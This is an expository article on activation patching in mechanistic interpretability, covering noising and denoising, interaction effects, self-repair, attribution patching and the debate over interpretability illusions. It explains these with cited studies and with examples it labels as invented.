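# Activation patching as evidence that neurons matter and as evidence of how they work

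## Neurons, attention and replacing activations

In activation patching, a researcher runs a neural network on some input, replaces a chosen part of its internal activity with values from another run or with an average, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers mainly use the method to find which parts of a language model a given behaviour depends on. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks. Bereska and Gavves (2024) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the field aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode.

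If replacing the activations of a group of neurons ruins a model's answer, the neurons matter for that answer. But the patching result often doesn't show what they do.

### How a transformer answers a question about its prompt

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early patching work, has 48 layers.

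The vector at each token is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the residual stream at token *i* after layer *l* is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *a* is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *m* that of its feed-forward network, or MLP.

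Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the current token, a head computes a vector called a query. It also computes two other vectors, a key and a value, at that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query, the higher that token's score. The head converts the scores into weights that sum to one, uses them to average the values, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream.

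The MLP works on one token at a time and cannot see the others. Leaving out some constants, it computes

$$n = \sigma(W_{in}\,x), \qquad m = W_{out}\,n$$

where *x* is a rescaled copy of the residual stream and σ is a nonlinear function. Each entry of *n* is a neuron, and the number in that entry is the neuron's activation. Every neuron has its own fixed output vector, a column of the matrix *W<sub>out</sub>*, and the MLP adds that vector to the residual stream in proportion to the activation. Overwriting a neuron's activation therefore changes how much of one fixed vector enters the stream at that token. Everything else that follows is the rest of the network responding.

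Because newer models compute *n* with an extra multiplicative gate, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) defines a neuron equivalently as one coordinate of the input to the MLP's last matrix. Some authors use the word more broadly, for any coordinate of any activation vector. In either sense, a neuron can represent more than one thing. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars.

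After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's residual stream by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results to add up to one, which gives the probabilities for the next token. The difference between two tokens' logits therefore determines the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 3.0 makes one token about twenty times as likely as the other (*e*<sup>3.0</sup> ≈ 20), and a difference of 0.6 makes it less than twice as likely.

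Suppose a prompt lists seven words, "lamp, river, coat, spoon, tiger, brick, apple", and then asks for the third. The model has to produce "coat" at the last token, but the MLPs there can't read from the list's positions. At some point attention has to move the word from an earlier token, and something in the residual streams has to make the right query match the key at "coat" rather than the one at "river".

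In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) studied 18 open models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters on tasks that require finding an item in the prompt. They found that, at the last token, the middle layers process the request and the late layers fetch the item. When they forced the models to divide the work this way, the models preserved 70% of the original probability of the correct token in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

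Models also seem to track an item's position in a list. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes experiments that copied the queries of certain attention heads from one list prompt into another. In some failures, the model chose the item at the same position as the answer in the prompt the queries came from, which suggests that the queries carried a position as well as the request.

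### A patching experiment, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the usual procedure, with a question about landmarks as the example:

1. Choose two similar prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Choose which activations to replace. They may be as coarse as the whole residual stream at one layer and token, or as fine as a single neuron.
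3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones. All later layers then compute from the altered values.
5. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt. Has "Paris" gained on "Rome"?
6. Repeat for other layers, tokens or components.

Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer 20 residual stream at the token "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

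The prompt that supplies the replacement values is called a counterfactual prompt, and it determines what the experiment can find. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from an Italian version of the same sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language, and that ending the prompt in "the country of" rather than "the city of" would locate what determines which fact about the landmark the model recalls. Patching can't detect components that behave identically on both prompts, however much the answer depends on them.

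A common metric for step 5 is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree, partly because it isn't affected by components that raise both logits equally, for example by making any city name more likely.

Patching can run in two directions. Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and the other corrupted. *Noising* puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, and *denoising* puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether the activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether they are sufficient to restore it.

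Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component. Suppose the behaviour requires signals from both component A and component B. Noising A alone breaks it, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either signal is enough, noising A does no harm while B is intact, and denoising A restores the behaviour. A null result may therefore mean only that the experimenter patched in the less informative direction.

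*Mean replacement* needs no second prompt. The researcher replaces an activation with its average over many prompts, which removes what varies between prompts and keeps what is constant. An older method sets the activation to zero, but zero has no special meaning for most neurons, and the choice between the two methods can determine the result. Yavuz tested twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while setting them to their average over other capital questions barely changed it. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12, so zeroing removed a constant that the answer depended on, and using the average preserved it.

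The method emerged in 2020. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) adapted a statistical technique for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that", set individual neurons to the values they take when "man" replaces "nurse", and measured the shift from "she" towards "he". In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. It swaps internal vectors between two inputs, and they used it to test whether a model followed a particular algorithm for reasoning about negation. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced "causal tracing", in which they corrupted the subject of a factual sentence with random noise, then restored one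 internal state at a time to see which recovered the correct answer. These names are all still in use, as are "resample ablation" and "causal mediation analysis". Heimersheim and Nanda advise against "causal tracing" because some authors use it only for the version with random noise and others use it for denoising in general.

### Twenty neurons and the third word

This experiment and its numbers are invented. A model reads the seven words from "lamp" to "apple" and has to name the third. In an ordinary run, "coat" leads the best wrong word by 3.0 logits. A researcher then applies mean replacement to twenty chosen neurons at every token of the prompt. Each neuron's average is taken over all tokens of many prompts, so the neuron now has the same value at every token. The lead falls by 80%, to 0.6 logits, so the model still slightly prefers "coat". When the researcher does the same to twenty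 random neurons from the same layers, the lead falls only to 2.9.

If the researcher had replaced activations with a separate average for each position in the list, any signal that depended only on an item's position would have survived.

Yavuz describes a real experiment of much the same form, a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing eighteen neurons changes the answer to "Simba" and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing eighteen random neurons from the same layers leaves that probability at 0.91. Yavuz accepts this as a causal experiment with an appropriate control, but adds that it does not show how many of the eighteen neurons the effect needs, or whether a different set would work as well.

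### Importance and mechanism

A part of a model has *causal importance* for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, given stated inputs, replacement values and metric. The phrase is standard. For example, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) introduces activation patching as a way to measure "the causal importance of a model component". The twenty neurons have causal importance for naming the third of seven words, with averages as the replacement values and the logit difference as the metric. The claim is limited to these conditions, so the experiment gives no evidence about lists of thirty words or about whether the same neurons matter for arithmetic.

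A *causal mechanism* describes what information a part carries, what operation it takes part in and how it affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the token "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". Someone who knows this can predict what the neuron will do with "Nobel Committee" or "world peace", which they could not do from an importance score alone. In their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) treat a mechanism as a causal chain from input to output and state that finding influential components is not enough for mechanistic understanding.

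At least four mechanisms could explain the fall from 3.0 to 0.6 for the twenty neurons. In *position encoding*, the neurons mark "coat" as the third item so that later layers can find it by its place. In *attention modulation*, they change where the model attends, for instance by adjusting a query so that a head attends to "coat" rather than the words beside it. In *working-memory disruption*, the neurons help hold the seven words in the residual stream, and replacing their activations degrades the stored words before the model retrieves one. In *confidence calibration*, they set the leading candidate's margin over the rest, whichever word it is.

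## What the effect of a patch measures

The metric fell from 3.0 logits in an ordinary run of the model to 0.6 in a run with twenty neurons fixed at their averages. The size of the fall depends on the neurons, but also on the direction of the patch, the prompts, the choice of metric and how the rest of the network responds when the neurons change. So this 80% fall does not mean that the neurons supply 80% of the model's ability to find the third word.

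### Necessity and sufficiency

When a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, noising and denoising can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda call the case that requires both signals an AND gate, and the case in which either is enough an OR gate. In their example A and B feed into a third component, C, and only C connects to the output. Patching one component at a time gives these results:

| Component | AND gate, noising | AND gate, denoising | OR gate, noising | OR gate, denoising |
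|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | breaks the behaviour | no effect | no effect | restores the behaviour |
| B | breaks the behaviour | no effect | no effect | restores the behaviour |
| C | breaks the behaviour | restores the behaviour | breaks the behaviour | restores the behaviour |

Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other, since A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND gate and sufficient but not necessary in the OR gate.

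A clean activation carries the results of earlier computation. Denoising C restores the output in both gates because C's saved value already reflects clean signals from A and B. For the same reason, denoising can miss the early parts of a circuit. In the toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", denoising single components identifies only the neuron that raises the logit of "Prize". Noising also identifies the attention head that feeds that neuron.

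Real transformers contain rough versions of both gates. A later head that uses an earlier head's output behaves like an AND gate, and redundant heads behave like an OR gate. An automated search can go wrong on either. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that denoises the inputs of an AND gate one at a time and discards any that make no difference, but leaves them clean. Restoring A alone doesn't change the output, so the search discards A. When it then restores B, both signals are present and the output recovers, so the search reports only B. If it had started with B, it would have reported only A.

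*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) describes sufficiency without necessity in a real model. When Pythia-1B, a small open model, is given eight examples that are all labelled "cat", it labels a description of a dog "cat" too. Copying in the outputs of just four of the model's 128 attention heads from a matching prompt with correct labels recovered 87.6% of the lost probability of "dog". Yet zeroing the heads that pushed most directly towards the wrong label did not remove the error. The two experiments aren't perfectly comparable, because the zeroed heads overlapped with the four but were not the same set, and zeroing them also hurt accuracy on ordinary prompts.

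### Prompts, corruption and metric

The choice of prompts matters because a patch can detect only what differs between them. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" would miss any component that determines that the answer should be a country.

In 2023 researchers were using many variants of activation patching, with little agreement about which was best. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared several of them on models of up to six billion parameters. One of their test cases was indirect object identification, which recurs throughout the patching literature. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit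 of 26 attention heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

Zhang and Nanda found that patching detected at most one of the three name movers, the heads that copy names, when they corrupted only the second "John", but that nearly every variant of the method detected all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which name is the answer but leaves both names in the opening clause. Replacing the first two names with random ones changes the names themselves, which lets patching detect the heads that copy them.

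The measured effect also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the token. Meng and colleagues used random noise, and their results suggested that the MLPs in the early-middle layers were especially important for recalling facts. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, first with noise and then by swapping one subject for another, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". The peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise. They recommend swaps, partly because noise can push the network into states that ordinary text doesn't produce, though they don't dismiss the noise result as an illusion.

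The choice of metric affects which heads patching detects. Two heads in the circuit, the negative name movers, push against the right answer. After a swap, the right name's probability was already down to 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching detected both heads when the effect was measured by logit difference, but only one when it was measured by probability.

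The measured effect of patching the twenty neurons depends heavily on the metric. The effect is 80% by logit difference. If "coat" and the best wrong word were the only candidates, the probability of "coat" would fall from 95% to 65%. Accuracy would not change, because "coat" would still rank first.

The logit difference can mislead too, particularly in denoising. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits on the clean prompt and trails by 3 on the corrupted one. A patch that damages the model so that it favours neither answer brings the difference to zero and appears to recover half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at each answer's score separately to catch this.

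### The interaction effect

Unlike gates, which are all-or-nothing, most patching effects vary in degree. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses four runs of the model to give a general account of the gap between noising and denoising.

Let *a* be the clean prompt, *a′* the corrupted prompt, *M* the patched component and *Y* the metric. *Y(a, M(a′))* is the metric when the model runs on the clean prompt with *M*'s activations taken from the corrupted one. In an example with invented numbers, *M* is the same twenty neurons as before, but the replacement activations come from a prompt with the same list that asks for the fifth word, "tiger". The metric is the logit of "coat" minus the logit of "tiger".

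| Prompt | Source of the neurons' activations | Notation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| asks for the third word | same prompt | *Y(a)* | 3.0 |
| asks for the third word | prompt asking for the fifth | *Y(a, M(a′))* | 0.6 |
| asks for the fifth word | prompt asking for the third | *Y(a′, M(a))* | −2.5 |
| asks for the fifth word | same prompt | *Y(a′)* | −3.0 |

Noising compares the top two rows and gives an effect of 2.4, while denoising compares the bottom two and gives 0.5. Both switch the neurons between the same two sets of activations, but the output changes almost five times as much when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt.

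Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising result the *pure indirect effect*. Everything that bypasses the component stays in its corrupted state, so the change can reach the output only through the component:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The *interaction effect* is the amount by which the component's effect grows or shrinks when the rest of the network switches from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

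$$\text{INT} = \big[Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))\big] - \big[Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')\big]$$

The first bracket is the noising effect and the second is the pure indirect effect. Rearranging gives

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$$

In the example, 2.4 = 0.5 + 1.9, so most of the measured effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The equation follows from the definitions and holds for any network, but the size of the interaction is an open question in any experiment.

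The AND and OR gates are the extreme cases. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, component A in the AND gate has a pure effect of 0 and an interaction of +1. In the OR gate, its pure effect of 1 and interaction of −1 cancel, so noising A doesn't change the output.

Mean replacement does not allow this split. The average activation over many prompts is not the activation that any one prompt produces, so there is no matching corrupted run in which to test the component. The example therefore needed a second prompt.

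Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts in which the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within that layer, so L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect | Interaction effect | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
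| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but the interaction cancels nearly all of it, and the head ranks twelfth under noising. For L9H6, the interaction reverses the sign of the effect, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that this name mover harms the model's performance.

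Denoising, in turn, can miss heads that noising finds. L5H5 helps the model detect that a name occurs twice. The corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, so the rest of the network does not use L5H5's clean output, and restoring it has almost no effect. The same head ranks second under noising. Using either direction alone would miss heads that are necessary to the circuit.

The interaction arises because the residual stream carries information around every component as well as through it, and later layers combine the two streams in nonlinear ways. If everything after the component were linear, apart from constants, the two contributions would simply add up and the interaction would be zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

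$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B$$

where *δ<sub>M</sub>* is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, *δ<sub>B</sub>* is the change in everything that bypasses it, and *H̄* holds the second derivatives of the metric, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction can therefore be large only if both changes are large and the network curves sharply between them.

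Small changes to the prompt should then make noising and denoising agree, and they do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads by each method and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order:

| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
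| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Using close prompts solves just part of the problem. When the names only swap places, the two rankings nearly match, but noising then leaves L5H5 and three similar heads out of the top 26. Those heads contribute almost entirely through the interaction, so noising misses them when the pair of prompts suppresses the interaction.

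Tests on artificial models can also make a method look more reliable than it is. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, for which they know the correct circuit. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component, so success on these programs is little evidence of how well the methods handle interaction in a trained language model.

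### Effects do not add up

When a researcher patches several components together, the components also interact. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit, by giving them activations from the corrupted prompt, lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads, including those 26, lowers it by only 3.68. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw this pattern in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it isn't produced only by averaging.

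The other 118 heads explain this. While the circuit is intact they help, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is removed they favour the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by about 1.1. If the circuit's effect were a share of the total, it would be 129% of what the attention heads contribute, which is impossible. The 80% for the twenty neurons is likewise not a share of the computation.

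Scores for single components can also understate the effect of a group. On the task about years, replacing the output of the MLP in layer 1 with its average lowers the metric by 0.374, and doing the same in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum, because each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other. Twenty neurons could have a large joint effect even if patching any one of them did almost nothing.

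### Self-repair

Later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the damage a patch does. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with seven billion parameters by comparing two measures of each layer's importance. The first was the layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The second was the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since damaging a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

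In one example they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 began to contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which had been suppressing the top answer, also suppressed it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for a model to learn such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that the compensation in these experiments made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so important components are still visible but look much weaker than they are.

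Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same behaviour in single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. Across several families of models, they found that self-repair was common but usually incomplete, and that it varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

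Part of the repair involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If the factor is *S* before the patch and *S′* after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

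where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5 and a ratio *S/S′* of 1.02. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale has hidden nearly two fifths of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. Neurons account for some of the rest. Certain MLP neurons partly erase what a head has written, and when the head's output disappears, so does the erasure.

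To find a backup, a researcher has to disable the component it backs up, because a negative interaction effect alone does not reveal one. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by removing all three name movers and measuring the other heads again. The effect of L10H10 barely changed, even though its interaction was clearly negative at −0.368. L10H2 had an interaction of only −0.074 but acted as a backup, and its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31.

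For most neurons, the direct effect can't serve as an alternative measure. The model computes its answer from the residual stream at the last token, so a neuron active at an earlier token, such as "coat" in the list, has a direct effect of zero. Its whole influence runs through later attention heads, so any patch to it also measures their response. That response can shrink the effect through repair, so a small effect is weak evidence that a neuron doesn't matter. The response can also enlarge the effect when later components malfunction.

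### Scanning neurons with gradients

Exact patching takes one run of the model for every component tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often start with *attribution patching*, an approximation that Neel Nanda proposed. It estimates the effect of a patch as

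$$\hat{\Delta} = \big(M(a') - M(a)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}$$

or the change in the activation times the slope of the metric at its current value. Two ordinary runs supply the activations, and one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, supplies the slopes for every neuron at once.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant from one activation to the other. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the method overlooks important components because that assumption fails. In one, a head already puts nearly all of its attention on one token. A tiny change to its query then makes almost no difference, so the slope is close to zero, but replacing the query entirely may move the attention elsewhere. Their correction for this recomputes the attention weights exactly and approximates only the steps after that.

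The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose they are +1.0 and −0.9, for a true effect of +0.1. If the approximation overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate falls to +0.01 and the component ranks far too low. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which are unlikely to all have the same cancellation.

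They recommend using attribution patching as a filter, then running exact patches on the components with the highest scores. The exact patches reveal which of those scores were too high, but can't recover components that the filter missed. To check for missed components, they patch random subsets of the rest, which gives a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to how later layers respond. The leading term in the error is half of *δ*<sup>⊤</sup>*Hδ*, where *δ* is the change in the activation and *H* holds the second derivatives of the metric. The same kind of curvature produces the interaction effect, but here it acts only on the component's own change. They compute the term with one extra backward pass and add it to the estimate. Dividing the term's size by that of the original estimate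 gives a reliability score, which flags the components that most need correcting.

In GPT-2 small, exact patching ranks head L4H11 seventh on the indirect-object task, while attribution patching underestimates its effect by more than a factor of four and ranks it 27th. The reliability score flagged the head, and the correction raised it to 12th. Results on other tasks were mixed. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five most important components, relative to the range of true effects. For the indirect-object task in Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version of the correction cut the error from 19.78% to 3.54%. For factual recall in the same model, the error fell only from 53.19% to 48.69%. In Pythia-410M, the single-step version more than doubled the error on the indirect-object task, from 22.34% to 47.48%, because the change in activation was too large for the approximation to hold.

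For neurons, the correction reduced the error by only 2–7% when the patch replaced the neuron's activation itself. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the activation having already passed through the neuron's own nonlinear function, so the remaining computation is closer to linear. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) instead patch a small number of components exactly, learn how the approximation errs on them, and use that pattern to correct the other estimates.

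All of these methods estimate the result of an exact patch, including the interaction effect. They also score components one at a time, so they can miss a group of neurons that matter only jointly, even if every individual estimate is right.

### The strongest claim of importance

A good experiment on the twenty neurons would use many lists and several kinds of counterfactual prompt, patch in both directions, and compare the results with those for random sets of neurons from the same layers. It would also report how much the effect varies across prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit, the pure effect varied across prompt pairs by more than its average size. Kramár and colleagues found components that had a real effect on only one prompt in a set, for instance because they responded to a particular name. Averaging the effect over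 the set makes such components look unimportant.

If the invented numbers held up under these checks, the researcher could say that on seven-word lists, the model's preference for the third word over the fifth depends on how these twenty neurons' activations differ between the two kinds of prompt. Giving the neurons the wrong activations removes 2.4 of the 3.0 logits by which the right word leads, far more than the same patch to random neurons does. As a group, the neurons are necessary for most of that lead when the rest of the network is intact and can compensate. They are not sufficient, because putting their clean activations into the run on the other prompt recovers only 0.5 of the 6.0 logits that separate the two runs.

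## Effects that the patch itself creates

A patched run mixes activations from two runs, so it can put the network into an internal state that no ordinary prompt produces. The answer may then change through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, so a patch could shift the answer from "coat" to "tiger" even if the patched neurons play no part in choosing between the two words in an ordinary run.

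### Patching along a direction

The best-known example involves patches on directions rather than whole neurons. The activations of a layer with 3,072 neurons form a vector of 3,072 numbers, and a direction is a weighted combination of those numbers. To patch along a direction, a researcher measures how far each prompt's activation vector extends along it and changes only that amount. If **v** is a direction of length one,

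$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{base}} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_{\text{base}})\,\mathbf{v}$$

The patch leaves the part of the activation at right angles to **v** unchanged. Researchers often find **v** with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for a direction along which patching produces a desired output.

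*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can succeed even if the model does not use that direction. This can happen when the direction combines two components. A *disconnected* component differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. A *dormant* component could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts.

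Suppose, in an invented example, that an activation consists of two numbers. It is (2, 0) when the prompt asks for the third word and (−2, 0) when the prompt asks for the fifth. Only the second number affects the output, and each unit of it adds one logit to the lead of "coat" over "tiger". The first number is disconnected and the second is dormant. A researcher patches from the third-word prompt into the fifth-word prompt:

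| What the patch copies | Activation after the patch | Change in the lead of "coat" |
|---|---|---|
| first number | (2, 0) | 0 |
| second number | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| both numbers | (2, 0) | 0 |
| direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | +2 |

The two activations have components √2 and −√2 along the diagonal direction. Multiplying the direction by the difference, 2√2, gives (2, 2). Adding that to (−2, 0) gives (0, 2), which neither prompt produces without the patch. The disconnected number differs between the prompts, and patching along the diagonal turns part of that difference into a change in the dormant number.

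The same thing can happen with ordinary neurons. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations but write opposite vectors to the residual stream, so their contributions cancel. Both have an activation of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another. Copying both activations from the first prompt to the second leaves their net contribution at zero, but copying only one leaves the neurons at 3 and 1, which produces a net contribution that never occurs in an ordinary run. A set of twenty neurons could easily include only one neuron of such a pair.

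### A direction in GPT-2 small

MLP layers have many dimensions in which disconnected components can lie. In GPT-2 small, the matrix *W<sub>out</sub>* maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the rest of the network.

Makelov and colleagues tested for the problem on the indirect-object task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token indicating whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts with the two names in opposite orders, using names and sentence templates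 that were not in the training data.

| What they patched | Fall in the right name's lead | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part that the name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
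| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP direction removed nearly half of the lead, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased the lead. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch activated a dormant pathway, whereas the residual-stream direction carries a signal the model uses. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful search doesn't show that the layer has learned anything about the task.

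They found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect. They also showed that a common way of editing facts, a small change to one MLP's weights, is nearly equivalent to patching a direction in this way across a range of layers. This may explain why such edits can work in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

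### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom, including Geiger, had developed DAS, reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, so a useful direction may well have a large disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues showed this with a toy network from the original paper. Its three hidden units have activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The third unit therefore carries the input to the output, yet removing the disconnected part of that unit's direction left only 20% of the patch's effect. Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching along what remains of the direction raises it only to 1.8.

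This result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5, so nothing is lost. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory then passes the test too, because only one direction in the hidden layer affects this network's output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is reliable.

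Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They regard flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything, since their own work with DAS often reaches much higher rates, such as 85%. They add that the logit difference can halve while the model's behaviour hardly changes, for example when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the metric by arguing that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping the answer alone. The factual-recall experiment is easier to fault because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it may encode nothing more general than the other prompt's answer.

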